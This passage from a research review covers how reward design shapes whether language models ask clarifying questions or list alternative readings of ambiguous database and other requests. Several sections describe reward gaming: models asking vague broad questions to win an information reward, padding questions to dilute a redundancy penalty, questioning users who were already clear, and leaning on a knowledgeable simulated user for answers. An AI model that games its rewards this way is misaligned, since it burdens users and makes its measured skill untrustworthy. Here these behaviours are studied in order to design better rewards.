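| Rewards for asking | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | d′ | Score of answers after asking |
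|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 1.78 | 76.8 |
| Ambiguity reward only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 1.68 | 70.0 |
| Information reward only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.85 | 73.3 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.45 | 65.7 |

Adding the ambiguity reward to the information reward roughly doubles d′, which means the model gets better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones and doesn't just ask more often. The information reward mainly improves the questions. In one test case, a prompted model asked for "more context" about an operating loss, and the user only rephrased the request. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then answered correctly.

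Using a frozen copy of the model to score the questions also matters. When the model being trained scored its own questions instead, it asked about only 23.3% of the ambiguous requests, and its overall score fell from 79.5 to 60.7, probably because the value of a given question kept changing during training.

With a false-alarm rate of 26.0%, about three in five of the model's clarifying questions would go to users who had already been clear, because only about 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous. The reward encourages these unnecessary questions. If the model assigns probability *q* to a request being ambiguous, the expected reward is 0.3*q* − 0.3(1 − *q*) for asking and −0.3*q* for not asking, so asking is better whenever *q* is above one third. If not asking about a clear request earned +0.3 instead of 0, the threshold would be one half. The false-alarm rate also depends on the starting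 model. Gemma 2 9B, trained in the same way, asked about 81.3% of the ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of the clear ones.

### When always asking or always listing pays

A model that can't yet tell ambiguous questions from clear ones may learn to handle every question the same way, using whichever approach earns more reward. The next table shows the rewards for two such approaches when each ambiguous question has two equally likely readings and all the SQL is correct. "Always respond to ambiguity" means listing both readings under IntentRL's reward and asking a clarifying question under the others.

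| Reward | Always guess: ambiguous | Always guess: clear | Always respond to ambiguity: ambiguous | Always respond to ambiguity: clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reference result for the first reply | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Double-turn preferences | 1/2 | 1, wins the tie | 1 | 1, loses the tie |
| IntentRL | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| CIGAsk's ambiguity reward | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.3 |

ACT assigns no points, but its labels do the same job, because a question in response to a clear request becomes the loser.

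These penalties work only if the training contains enough clear questions. Under IntentRL's reward, always listing earns more than always guessing when over half of the questions are ambiguous. In AMBROSIA's training set only 30% are, so guessing earns 0.85 per question and listing 0.65. Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous questions until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one, which changed the rewards to 0.63 for guessing and 0.88 for listing. When they left out this step, full coverage fell from 74.1% to 9.2%, while precision on clear questions rose from 74.7% to 81.7%. They attribute the drop in coverage to the clear questions being easy, so that the model soon earns steady rewards for single answers and rarely gets a useful signal from the ambiguous questions.

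The same mix can also produce too many alternatives. On Abg-CoQA, IntentRL included the right answer to 90.9% of the clear questions, but only 40.7% of the answers it gave were right. Without the rebalancing, this precision was 82.1%, but full coverage of the ambiguous questions fell from 61.0% to 15.5%. On AMBROSIA, the trained model's precision on clear questions was 74.7%, which implies that about half of its responses to them, or over 150, contained only the right result. *Probing Ambiguity* counted far fewer such responses, even with the ambiguous questions included, so the two evaluations must differ in what they count as an extra result.

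Some methods include no penalty for needless questions. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a model for tasks such as booking hotels and trains. The model earned points for putting its reasoning and a clarifying question in the required format, and more points if another model judged the question to be good, so a direct answer couldn't earn full marks. The trained model still completed 46.2% of its tasks, up from 25.6%, in an average of 5.8 turns instead of 8.1. But the test tasks required the agent to gather details from the user, so they don't show the harm of asking when nothing is missing. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward could lead to long or repetitive questioning in other settings.

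*When and What to Ask* trains a model on requests with details removed and subtracts 2 points from its reward if it is still asking questions on the last allowed turn. This prevents endless questions, but it wouldn't stop the model from opening every conversation with a question.

A model can also exploit a reward for information by asking very broad questions. *InfoPO* (2026) rewards a question according to how much the user's reply changes what the agent is likely to do next. "Could you tell me more?" may prompt a long reply that greatly changes the agent's likely next step without supplying the missing detail. To check for this, the paper compares broad questions with requests for a specific item, such as an order number, after matching the replies for length.

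*Asking What Matters* (2026), on software engineering, directly penalises generic questions. It also deducts points for questions that the request already answers, in proportion to their share of all the questions asked. A model could reduce this second penalty by asking more questions, because one redundant question among five loses fewer points than one among two.

A simpler way to stop vague questions from working is to limit what the simulated user reveals. CIGAsk's simulator is told to supply only the detail that the assistant asks for, in under 20 words, and to object if the question is vague. AmbigSQL's simulator reveals the whole request whatever the assistant asks. Inaccurate replies can do as much damage as overly helpful ones. When a 3-billion-parameter model played the user in CIGAsk's training, only one of eight replies checked by hand matched the user's intended meaning, and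 the trained model asked for clarification on 46.2% of the ambiguous requests instead of 87.3%.

Penalties on clear questions also work as intended only if the questions are clear. BIRD has thousands of questions with one reference each, but a question with one reference can still be ambiguous. If a developer used BIRD for this part of the training, IntentRL's reward would halve the model's score for answering "Who is the tallest superhero?" with both the single name that the reference returns and the full list of those who tie.

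## Does skill with ambiguous database questions carry over to other tasks?

Researchers who write that skill with ambiguous database questions "generalises" can mean three things. A model trained on AMBROSIA might handle ambiguous questions about databases it has never seen, including kinds of ambiguity that its training left out. It might also notice ambiguity in tasks that involve no SQL, such as requests for code, emails or travel plans. The third meaning does not depend on training. If models that guess silently on database questions also guess silently elsewhere, a database test would predict how they behave in general.

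Training on one set of databases helps with another. None of the studies cited here trains a model on ambiguous SQL and then tests it on ambiguity in a different task, but experiments with mathematics and medicine give some idea of what to expect. The same model can return too few answers to database questions and too many on other tasks.

### New databases

Saparina and Lapata trained a small model with IntentRL, which rewards a model for covering every reading of an ambiguous question, and tested it on AmbiQT without further training. It reached 49.1% full coverage. The same small model reached 9.1% after supervised fine-tuning on AMBROSIA, and a prompted model with 235 billion parameters reached 38.2%.

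Some of that lead could come from writing better SQL. Every AmbiQT question has two reference queries, so the share of questions with at least one correct query equals twice the recall minus the full coverage. Dividing full coverage by that share gives how often a model that found at least one reading found both.

| Model | Found at least one reading | Found both | Found both, given at least one |
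|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 31.7% | 9.3% | 29% |
| Qwen3 235B, prompted | 82.8% | 38.2% | 46% |
| Qwen3 4B, supervised fine-tuning on AMBROSIA | 56.7% | 9.1% | 16% |
| Qwen3 4B, IntentRL on AMBROSIA | 84.7% | 49.1% | 58% |

Supervised fine-tuning improved the small model's SQL on the new databases, but the model returned the second reading less often than before. On AMBROSIA, the same fine-tuned model had covered every reading of 58.8% of the ambiguous questions. Saparina and Lapata conclude that it had learned AMBROSIA's database structures and common query templates. IntentRL and the 235B model found at least one reading about equally often, so IntentRL's lead in full coverage comes mostly from adding the second reading more often.

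This is transfer to new databases, but only partly to a new kind of ambiguity. In one AMBROSIA question, "experience" could refer to a column of minimum years or a column of preferred years. In AmbiQT, a request for students' "ids" could refer to `admission_number` or `roll_number`. In both cases, one word fits two columns, and Saparina and Lapata say this shared vagueness is why transfer is possible at all. AmbiQT's duplicated columns and ready-made totals are less similar to AMBROSIA's ambiguities, but they make up only about 13% of the full collection, and the published scores do not separate them. Training only on AMBROSIA's attachment and scope questions and testing on its vague ones would be a cleaner test of transfer to a new kind of ambiguity.

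AmbiQT contains only ambiguous questions, so the scores don't show whether IntentRL would also list alternatives for clear ones. In *Probing Ambiguity*'s test on AMBROSIA, IntentRL wrote five queries for every question, clear or ambiguous, and the five gave about three different results on average.

### AIR, which needs no training

AIR, the method that *Probing Ambiguity* proposes, relies on prompts for a general-purpose model. For the request "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas", it works like this:

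1. One model call states the likeliest reading in words, here that the price applies to both kinds of business. If the model is at least 95% confident that no other reading is reasonable, the search ends.
2. A second call sees that reading and has to find a different one. It proposes that the price applies only to the wellness programs. AIR drops a rival with a confidence below 50%, and otherwise searches for another, up to five readings in all.
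3. A third call writes a query for each reading. AIR runs the queries and removes any that return the same result as another. The two here return two rows and six rows.
4. Because the results differ, AIR asks the user which reading they meant and shows what each one returns.

AIR took about 40 seconds per question, and more than half of that went on looking for rivals.

*Probing Ambiguity* also tested the model when it was given only the schema, as it might be at a company that doesn't want to send customer records to an outside provider. The queries still ran on the full database. The table gives F1 scores.

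| Test set | Method | F1 with database contents in the prompt | F1 with schema only | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBROSIA | IntentRL | 0.786 | 0.618 | 21% |
| | AIR with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.729 | 0.679 | 7% |
| | AIR with gpt-oss-20b | 0.718 | 0.626 | 13% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted for several readings | 0.610 | 0.548 | 10% |
| AmbiQT | IntentRL | 0.594 | 0.570 | 4% |
| | AIR with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.686 | 0.675 | 2% |

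*Probing Ambiguity* attributes IntentRL's larger loss on AMBROSIA to shortcuts the model learned in training that depend on the stored data. The small loss on AmbiQT fits that explanation, since IntentRL never trained on those databases. But the loss could also be small simply because AmbiQT's ambiguities are in the schema, which the model could still see.

A model can also have good reason to use the stored data. The stored data make the gym question ambiguous, and a query for horror films has to spell "Horror" as the table does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no special training on AMBROSIA and, when prompted directly, still lost 10% once the data were hidden, so perhaps half of IntentRL's loss is the ordinary effect of hiding the data. The rest suggests that IntentRL learned to work with AMBROSIA's tiny tables, which fit into a prompt, unlike a company's tables. Its tendency to write a query for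 each plausible column carried over to new databases much better.

On AmbiQT, AIR had the higher F1, but IntentRL found both readings for 52.5% of the questions, compared with 43.9% for AIR. These figures come from a slightly different set of questions and scoring program than Saparina and Lapata's 49.1%. AIR's main failing is that it sometimes fails to find a second reading. For the AMBROSIA question about experience, it returned the minimum years and never proposed the preferred years.

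AIR is not entirely independent of AMBROSIA either, because its prompts include five worked examples from that dataset. Its AmbiQT score therefore also shows how far those examples carry over.

### Separate training is not transfer

IntentRL also works on Abg-CoQA's questions about passages, but Saparina and Lapata trained a separate model for that task. Their results show that one training method suits both tasks, but a model trained on databases might still be no better with passages. Results for ACT have the same limitation, because Chen and colleagues trained it separately on each of their datasets.

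In an appendix section on generalisation to open-domain question answering, Saparina and Lapata also report results on AmbigQA, the set of general-knowledge questions. IntentRL's F1 on the ambiguous ones was 13.6, against 11.2 for supervised fine-tuning and 6.3 for prompting. However, they first applied the same training procedure to AmbigQA, so this isn't transfer from SQL. All the scores are low partly because the model had to answer from memory, and it got no credit for recognising a second meaning if it didn't know the fact.

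Outside SQL, the AMBROSIA-trained model scored about the same as the original on two standard exams. It scored 92.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 92.2% for the original, and 80.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 80.0%. Learning to list the possible readings of a database question therefore did not harm its general performance. But each of these exam questions has one right answer, so the scores don't measure whether the model became better at noticing ambiguity.

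Two other studies use "generalisation" to mean that a method works with more than one model. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), on open-ended conversations, repeated its training on a second model, Gemma 3 27B, and got similar gains. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trained one model to ask questions on behalf of an agent. That model also helped agents built on other models, adding an average of 1.2 questions per task. Neither result involves a new task. *Asking What Matters* trained an eight-billion-parameter model for software engineering that matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. The paper describes the training procedure as general but leaves other fields to future work.

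### Transfer between tasks without SQL

A few studies train a model on one task and test it on another. In *When and What to Ask*, researchers trained a version of Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics and medical questions with details removed. They then tested it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, altered in the same way. Before training, the model obtained all the missing details in 15.0% of the conversations that ended in an answer. After training, it did so in 83.6%, almost the same as on mathematics (83.0%).

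Final answers to the science questions also improved, from 9.0% correct to 46.3%. The model's improvement at science explains part of this, because its accuracy on the complete questions rose from 30.9% to 49.7%. That improvement doesn't explain why the model obtained so many more of the missing details. But a language model had used the same kind of prompt to remove details from all the questions, so the model being tested could have learned to recognize questions edited in this way.

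Training on one kind of faulty request also helped with another. A second version, which learned to correct confident false claims in a user's question, reached 61.7% accuracy on questions with missing details, about the same as the version trained for them (61.5%). But it asked an unnecessary follow-up in 14.1% of conversations, compared with 3.0% for the other version.

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, trained small models on mathematics problems, half of which had a necessary sentence deleted. The model had to report that information was missing, and the training program then supplied the sentence. On a balanced mixture of complete and incomplete problems, Qwen2.5 1.5B went from detecting 41.9% of the incomplete ones to detecting 86.1%. The precision they report implies that false alarms rose only from about 2% to 3.5%. Together, these changes raise d′, which measures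 how well a model separates complete from incomplete problems, from 1.8 to 2.9.

They then deleted information from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and from CommonsenseQA. The same model's success rate on CommonsenseQA rose by more than 18 percentage points, with no training on either dataset. But these two test sets contain only incomplete questions, so a model that had merely become more likely to report missing information would also improve on them. The model also never had to work out what to ask a user.

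*When and What to Ask* also used IN3, a set of instructions for software agents, each labelled vague or clear. After training on mathematics and medicine, Qwen asked about 94.1% of the vague tasks, up from 64.7%, but it also asked about 37.5% of the clear ones, up from none. The published rates would all fit a test of 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones. If so, Qwen asked about only five more vague tasks and three more clear ones than before.

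In *Reasoning While Asking*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model called PIR to interrupt its own reasoning with questions to a simulated user. They tested it on Abg-CoQA, which was not among the training sets they describe. They averaged each model's accuracy on ambiguous questions with its accuracy on clear ones, and PIR (60.0%) beat GPT-4o (55.5%). Calculating d′ from the same results gives a different ranking.

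| Test | Model | Asks when ambiguous or vague | Asks when clear | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN3 | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.7% | 0% | 1.9 |
| | The same, trained on mathematics and medicine | 94.1% | 37.5% | 1.7 |
| Abg-CoQA | GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% | 0.69 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.32 |
| | PIR | 49.5% | 29.5% | 0.53 |

(A rate of 0% would make d′ infinite, so the IN3 values use the standard correction of adding half a response to each count.)

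On IN3, training made the model ask much more often but apparently no better at choosing when to ask, although 25 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate improvement or decline. On Abg-CoQA, PIR asks far more often than GPT-4o and separates ambiguous questions from clear ones about equally well. Chen, Jiang and colleagues did not test PIR's starting model on Abg-CoQA, so it is unknown how much of PIR's behaviour there came from training.

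Another of their results shows that asking can raise a score even when the questions aren't ambiguous. They trained a version of PIR on mathematics conversations and tested it on TriviaQA, a set of factual quiz questions. The trained model got 45.5% right when GPT-4o-mini played the user, but 20.1% when it had no user to ask. The starting model got 19.8%. GPT-4o-mini gets 81.4% of these questions right on its own, so the model may have learned to consult someone who knows the answer. A shop manager who asks for an average rental price doesn't know the answer, so a model can't get it by asking the manager.

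*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* tested whether CIGAsk, a model trained on financial tables and reports, would start to ask about everything. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of 500 TriviaQA questions and 9.4% of 500 NQ Open questions. It asked far more often about ambiguous financial questions, so it had not learned to ask regardless of the task. The researchers did not label which TriviaQA and NQ Open questions were ambiguous, so it is harder to tell whether CIGAsk missed ambiguities. NQ Open takes its questions from the same source as AmbigQA, where many have several valid answers, so 9.4% could easily be too low.

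The ability to explain what is missing from a question may carry over less easily than the ability to notice that something is missing. *Abstain-R1* trains a three-billion-parameter model to decline questions that can't be answered and to explain why. Its full training began with examples from many fields, so its good results on two unseen benchmarks are not transfer from a single task. In one comparison, the researchers skipped those examples and used only reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. On a test that mixes mathematics with other subjects, the model went from declining 9.4% of unanswerable questions to declining 65.1%, but it correctly explained the problem in only 8.5% of them. When its training included the examples from many fields, it explained 55.1% correctly.

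### Reasons to expect transfer from SQL, and reasons to doubt it

Some ambiguities in database questions come from English itself, so they also appear in other requests. In "Invite the managers and engineers from Berlin", "from Berlin" may or may not apply to the managers. AMBROSIA's request for screenwriters and editors on work-for-hire contracts has the same ambiguity, which matters just as much when an assistant is sending invitations as when it is querying a database. IntentRL's instructions to the model, which hardly mention databases, are to consider different interpretations of the question and then answer each one. That approach makes sense for almost any request.

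But a model working in SQL has two kinds of help that it would often lack elsewhere. First, the schema lists most of the options, so the model can find many ambiguities by checking whether a word fits two columns. There is no such list of what "a short speech for my sister's wedding" might include. Second, running the queries shows whether two readings lead to different answers. In training, the result determines the reward, and in use, AIR discards alternative readings that don't change the answer. The first two steps of AIR would work for a travel plan, but the third would not, so the assistant would have no easy way to discard readings that make no difference to the traveller.

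Transfer from mathematics is weak evidence for transfer from SQL, because ambiguity can be harder to notice than missing information. A model that tries to solve a math problem with a deleted number will usually get stuck. With the film question, it can write a query for the average of the daily prices and get $2.00 without getting stuck. SQL training might therefore teach a harder and more useful skill than the mathematics experiments do, or one that depends more on the schema.

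The response a model learned may also be wrong for the new task. Returning a result for each interpretation is sensible when the results are numbers, but an assistant can't send two versions of an invitation and let the user choose. How often a model should treat a request as ambiguous may differ too. IntentRL trains on three ambiguous questions for every clear one, and a model that treated ordinary office requests as ambiguous that often would interrupt people constantly.

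Skill with ambiguous database questions probably carries over best to code. A program has function names and data types that limit what a request can mean, and running two versions can show where they differ. The skill should carry over less easily to questions about a document, which limits the possible answers but can't be run, and least easily to open-ended writing. Equal improvement on all three would be good evidence that a database-trained model had learned something more general than checking columns.

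### Whether a model that guesses on SQL guesses elsewhere

Saparina and Lapata gave four untrained Qwen3 models the same instructions to look for several readings, once with AMBROSIA's databases and once with Abg-CoQA's passages.

| Prompted model | Full coverage on AMBROSIA | Full coverage on Abg-CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 3.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 3.1% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 18.3% | 45.5% |
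| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 12.2% | 50.4% |

The models that did best on database questions did not reliably do best on passages. The 4B Instruct model covered less than a quarter as many database questions as the 235B Instruct model, yet tied with it on passages. The models also tended to make different mistakes on the two tasks. On ambiguous database questions, all four models had higher precision than recall, because they tended to leave readings out. On passages, recall was higher than precision, because the models offered answers that matched no reference. Even on clear passage questions, more than half of their answers were wrong or unnecessary.

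The coverage figures aren't directly comparable, because SQL is harder to write than a short answer and because a language model judged the passage answers while the queries were scored by execution match. Even so, the figures give little support for using a database score to predict behaviour on another task.

Without instructions to look for several readings, behaviour was more similar across the two datasets. The 4B Instruct model never asked a clarifying question or mentioned an ambiguity on either one, although the prompt requested a single answer in a fixed format, which left little room for anything else. Models in other studies also guess by default. Gemma 3 27B asked for clarification less than 3% of the time before its training in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, and the ten models that Su and Cardie tested on general knowledge hardly ever asked. If nearly every model guesses on every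 task, a database test will predict guessing elsewhere but won't help anyone choose between models.

The same model's results vary much more between studies. On IN3, Qwen2.5 7B asked only about vague tasks. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping task, before training, it asked more often when the request was clear. The prompts differed, and most of its questions in the shopping task were sales offers, but nobody could have predicted one result from the other.

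A proper test would need a larger comparison, with perhaps 20 models from several developers and the same prompt for every task. Researchers would calculate each model's d′ and threshold for asking on each task, then check whether the models ranked similarly across tasks. They would also have to control for general ability, because a stronger model may do better on every task for reasons unrelated to ambiguity.

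### An experiment on transfer from SQL

Saparina and Lapata have released their code, data and models, so a small first test would take little work. A researcher could take the models trained on AMBROSIA and Abg-CoQA, test each on the other's dataset, and compare the results with those of the original Qwen3 4B. The two trained models' instructions already differ only in a few lines about the form of the answer.

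The result would be hard to interpret, however, because training on AMBROSIA changes several things at once. The model gets more practice with SQL, learns an output format, becomes more willing to list alternatives and perhaps gets better at recognising ambiguity. A fuller experiment would start four copies of one model and train each for the same number of steps:

1. The first copy trains on ambiguous and clear database questions, with a reward for responding correctly to each.
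2. The second trains only on clear questions about the same databases. It shows what extra SQL practice does by itself.
3. The third gets the same mixture of questions as the first, but its reward encourages it to ask or list alternatives on a random selection of them, whether or not they are ambiguous. It becomes as willing to respond to ambiguity as the first copy without learning when to do so.
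4. The fourth trains directly on the new task and shows how much improvement is possible there.

The new tasks should include code, questions about documents, and actions that an assistant can't undo, such as sending an email. Each task needs groups of three matched requests like SpecBridge's, and independent judges should review the requests. Different people should write the test requests and the training questions, or the model may succeed by recognising a familiar style.

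All four copies would answer under the same two prompts, one that permits clarifying questions and one that doesn't mention them. The researchers would count a relevant question or a correct list of alternatives as a response to ambiguity. They would also check the answers to the clear requests, so that they don't mistake better coding or reading for better judgement about when to ask.

Some invented results show why the comparison copies and the clear requests matter:

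| Training | Responds when ambiguous | Responds when clear | d′ on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear SQL only | 20% | 5% | 0.80 |
| Ambiguous SQL, if only willingness carries over | 60% | 29% | 0.81 |
| Ambiguous SQL, if recognition carries over | 60% | 8% | 1.66 |
| The new task itself | 80% | 5% | 2.49 |

In the second and third rows, the model responds to three times as many ambiguous requests as the copy trained on clear SQL. A test without clear requests would show the same success for both rows. But the model has become better at recognising ambiguity only in the third row, where it gains 0.86 of a possible 1.69, about half as much as training on the new task would give. The copy trained with random rewards should have results similar to the second row. If its results matched the third row, recognising ambiguity in SQL would not be the cause of the gain.

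The test would need to be larger than SpecBridge. Doubling the number of groups would reduce the margin of error on a difference between two d′ values from about 0.35 to about 0.25, which is enough to detect the gain in the third row but not a gain of 0.2. Each copy would also need several training runs, because reinforcement learning can produce noticeably different models from the same data.
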